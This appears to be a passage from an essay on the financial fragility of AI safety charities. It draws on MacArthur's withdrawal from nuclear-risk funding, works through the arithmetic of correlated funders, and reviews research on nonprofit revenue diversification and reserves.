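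The MacArthur Foundation decided at the end of 2020 to stop funding work on nuclear risk, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It gave strategic rather than financial reasons. Its *Nuclear Challenges* describes an evaluation that found grantees were reducing nuclear risk, but saw no clear route to the programme's goal of an international agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. Having an endowment did not stop MacArthur from ending its support when the programme fell short of the ambitious target its trustees had set.

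The foundation phased out its funding more gradually than most funders could. It spent another $30 million over three years, or $10 million a year, down from about $17 million a year from 2015 to 2020. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, still lost a grant of $335,000 a year, about 28% of its $1.2 million budget, its director told supporters (Tierney (2021), in *‘A big blow’*).

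Grantees were slow to replace the money they lost when the MacArthur Foundation ended its nuclear funding. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on interviews with 68 people, about half from grantee organisations. Nearly half of the ten core organisations that MacArthur supported to the end had found some replacement funding, though it might have been only a small part of what they were losing. Most of the ten were worried about keeping up their work. As in medical research, much of the harm fell on newcomers. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly for lack of money.

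Toma had predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The interviews give some support for this but do not measure it, and they ended in July 2024, too early to show what happened after the last grants ran out. MacArthur was also closing other large programmes, and grantees said in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* that nuclear security faced the most serious difficulties because it had so few other funders.

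In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York, another endowed foundation, launched a joint fund with Longview Philanthropy and others. It began with $10.2 million for two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025), about a third of what MacArthur used to give each year. The first round awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the value of the promising proposals it received, which totaled more than $68 million (Longview Philanthropy, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*). Carnegie now calls itself the field's largest philanthropic funder (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026).

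Nuclear security had lost donors before. The number of foundations making grants in international security fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994, according to figures in *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025). The Ford Foundation was among those that left later. The Hewlett Foundation ran a nuclear programme from 2008 to 2014 and had always meant it to be temporary (ORS Impact, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative*, 2015). Many organisations turned to governments for support, but that money later shrank too.

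Yearly totals are available only second-hand, in the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. They rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell 68% to $27.2 million in 2021, the largest fall in the series. The coefficient of variation is about 0.39. Most of the drop came before MacArthur decided to leave, so its departure cannot be the main cause. Late entries and multi-year grants may explain part of the drop, as they do in the AI safety databases.

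Funding for nuclear groups shrank even as the danger of nuclear war grew. MacArthur did not reverse its decision when Russia invaded Ukraine about a year later. AI safety, by contrast, has a growing pool of donors, and Coefficient Giving has shown no sign of leaving. But Coefficient Giving's grantees depend on it more heavily than nuclear groups depended on MacArthur, and they cannot count on three years' notice if it does leave.

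### The arithmetic of combining funders

The usual advice to a charity in this position is to find a second source of income. How much a second source helps depends on its correlation with the first. A correlation of 1 means the two always rise and fall together, and 0 means they have no tendency to do so.

Take two funders that each give 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so each has a coefficient of variation of 0.50. Together they give 20. The variance of the total is the sum of the two variances plus twice the correlation times the two standard deviations:

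variance = 5² + 5² + 2 × correlation × 5 × 5

If the funders move independently, the last term is zero and the variance is 50. The standard deviation is then about 7.1, and dividing it by 20 gives a coefficient of variation of 0.35. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance is 90, the standard deviation is about 9.5 and the coefficient of variation is 0.47, only slightly lower than with one funder.

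| Funders | Correlation | Average total | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 10 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| Two | 0 | 20 | 7.1 | 0.35 |
| Two | 0.8 | 20 | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| Ten | 0 | 100 | 15.8 | 0.16 |
| Ten | 0.8 | 100 | 45.3 | 0.45 |

Adding more funders of the same kind soon stops making income steadier. With a correlation of 0.8 between funders, the coefficient of variation cannot fall below about 0.45 however many there are, and two independent funders would provide steadier income than a thousand correlated ones.

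A second source can also make income less steady. Suppose a group receives an average of 10 a year with a standard deviation of 2, and adds an independent funder that gives an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 10. The coefficient of variation of its income rises from 0.20 to 0.51. The group is still better off, because it never has less money than before, but it would be unwise to hire permanent staff based on its income in good years.

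### What happens when charities diversify

Charities with several kinds of income tend to have steadier revenue. Carroll and Stater (2009), in *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations*, found that American nonprofits could reduce the volatility of their revenue by relying more equally on earned income, investments and contributions. William Foster, a consultant to nonprofits, drew a more practical lesson from their results, telling Ruvinsky in *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket* that "the first 5 or 10 percent of diversification matter the most".

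The formula gives the same result. If a charity moves a tenth of its income from one funder to a second, independent funder that is equally volatile, the coefficient of variation of its income falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Moving from a 60–40 split to an even one lowers it by less than 0.01. This is encouraging for a small AI safety group that could never raise half its budget outside Coefficient Giving. But the calculation covers only ordinary ups and downs, and a charity that gets a tenth of its money elsewhere still loses 90% of its income if its main funder leaves.

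Other research is less favourable to diversification. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* tested the idea, borrowed from investment theory, that a charity can gain stability by accepting a somewhat lower income, and found that this trade-off "should not be taken for granted". ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager statistically combined decades of such studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. They explain in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* that diversification sometimes helped, sometimes made no difference and sometimes did harm.

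The studies disagree partly because some measured volatility and others measured growth, assets or survival. Hung and Hager also describe drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Each new funding source takes staff time, and a government contract may not cover the full cost of the work it pays for. Donors may hold back if they think a charity already gets enough from the government. But a charity with several funders is freer to disagree with any one of them.

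Choi (2025), in *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, used tax filings from 2004 to 2012 to measure how far the revenue of more than 10,600 American nonprofits strayed from each one's own growth trend. Nonprofits with a more even mix of grants, donations, fees and investment income had steadier revenue before the recession of 2008 and 2009, but the benefit faded once the recession began and many sources of income fell at once.

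The type of income mattered more. Government grants and fees for services made revenue steadier, while investment income made it more volatile, especially during the crisis. A foundation that depends on investment income faces the same shock. Even so, private contributions to human service charities, such as food banks and homeless shelters, rose by 15.2% between 2007 and 2010, according to figures Choi cites. Federal stimulus money also helped these charities.

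AI safety groups have more in common with the charities that Choi classes as "public and social benefits", which include advocacy and science organisations. These charities depend heavily on grants and gifts, and donors tend to put more urgent needs first in a crisis. Diversification made their revenue steadier before the recession, but not during it, and made revenue more volatile afterwards. Actual outcomes may have been worse, because Choi left out organisations with fewer than seven years of filings, so the study probably missed many that closed.

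*Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk* instead proposes looking for funding sources that tend to move in opposite directions, to avoid losing several at once. An AI safety group would find this difficult because so much of the field's money comes from technology shares. Government grants are one of the few large sources that do not depend directly on technology share prices, although a deep recession could reduce public budgets too. Choi's advice to keep financial reserves is easier to follow. Two months' expenses in the bank would have covered many of the interruptions that Tham and colleagues studied, at a fraction of the cost of finding a second major funder.
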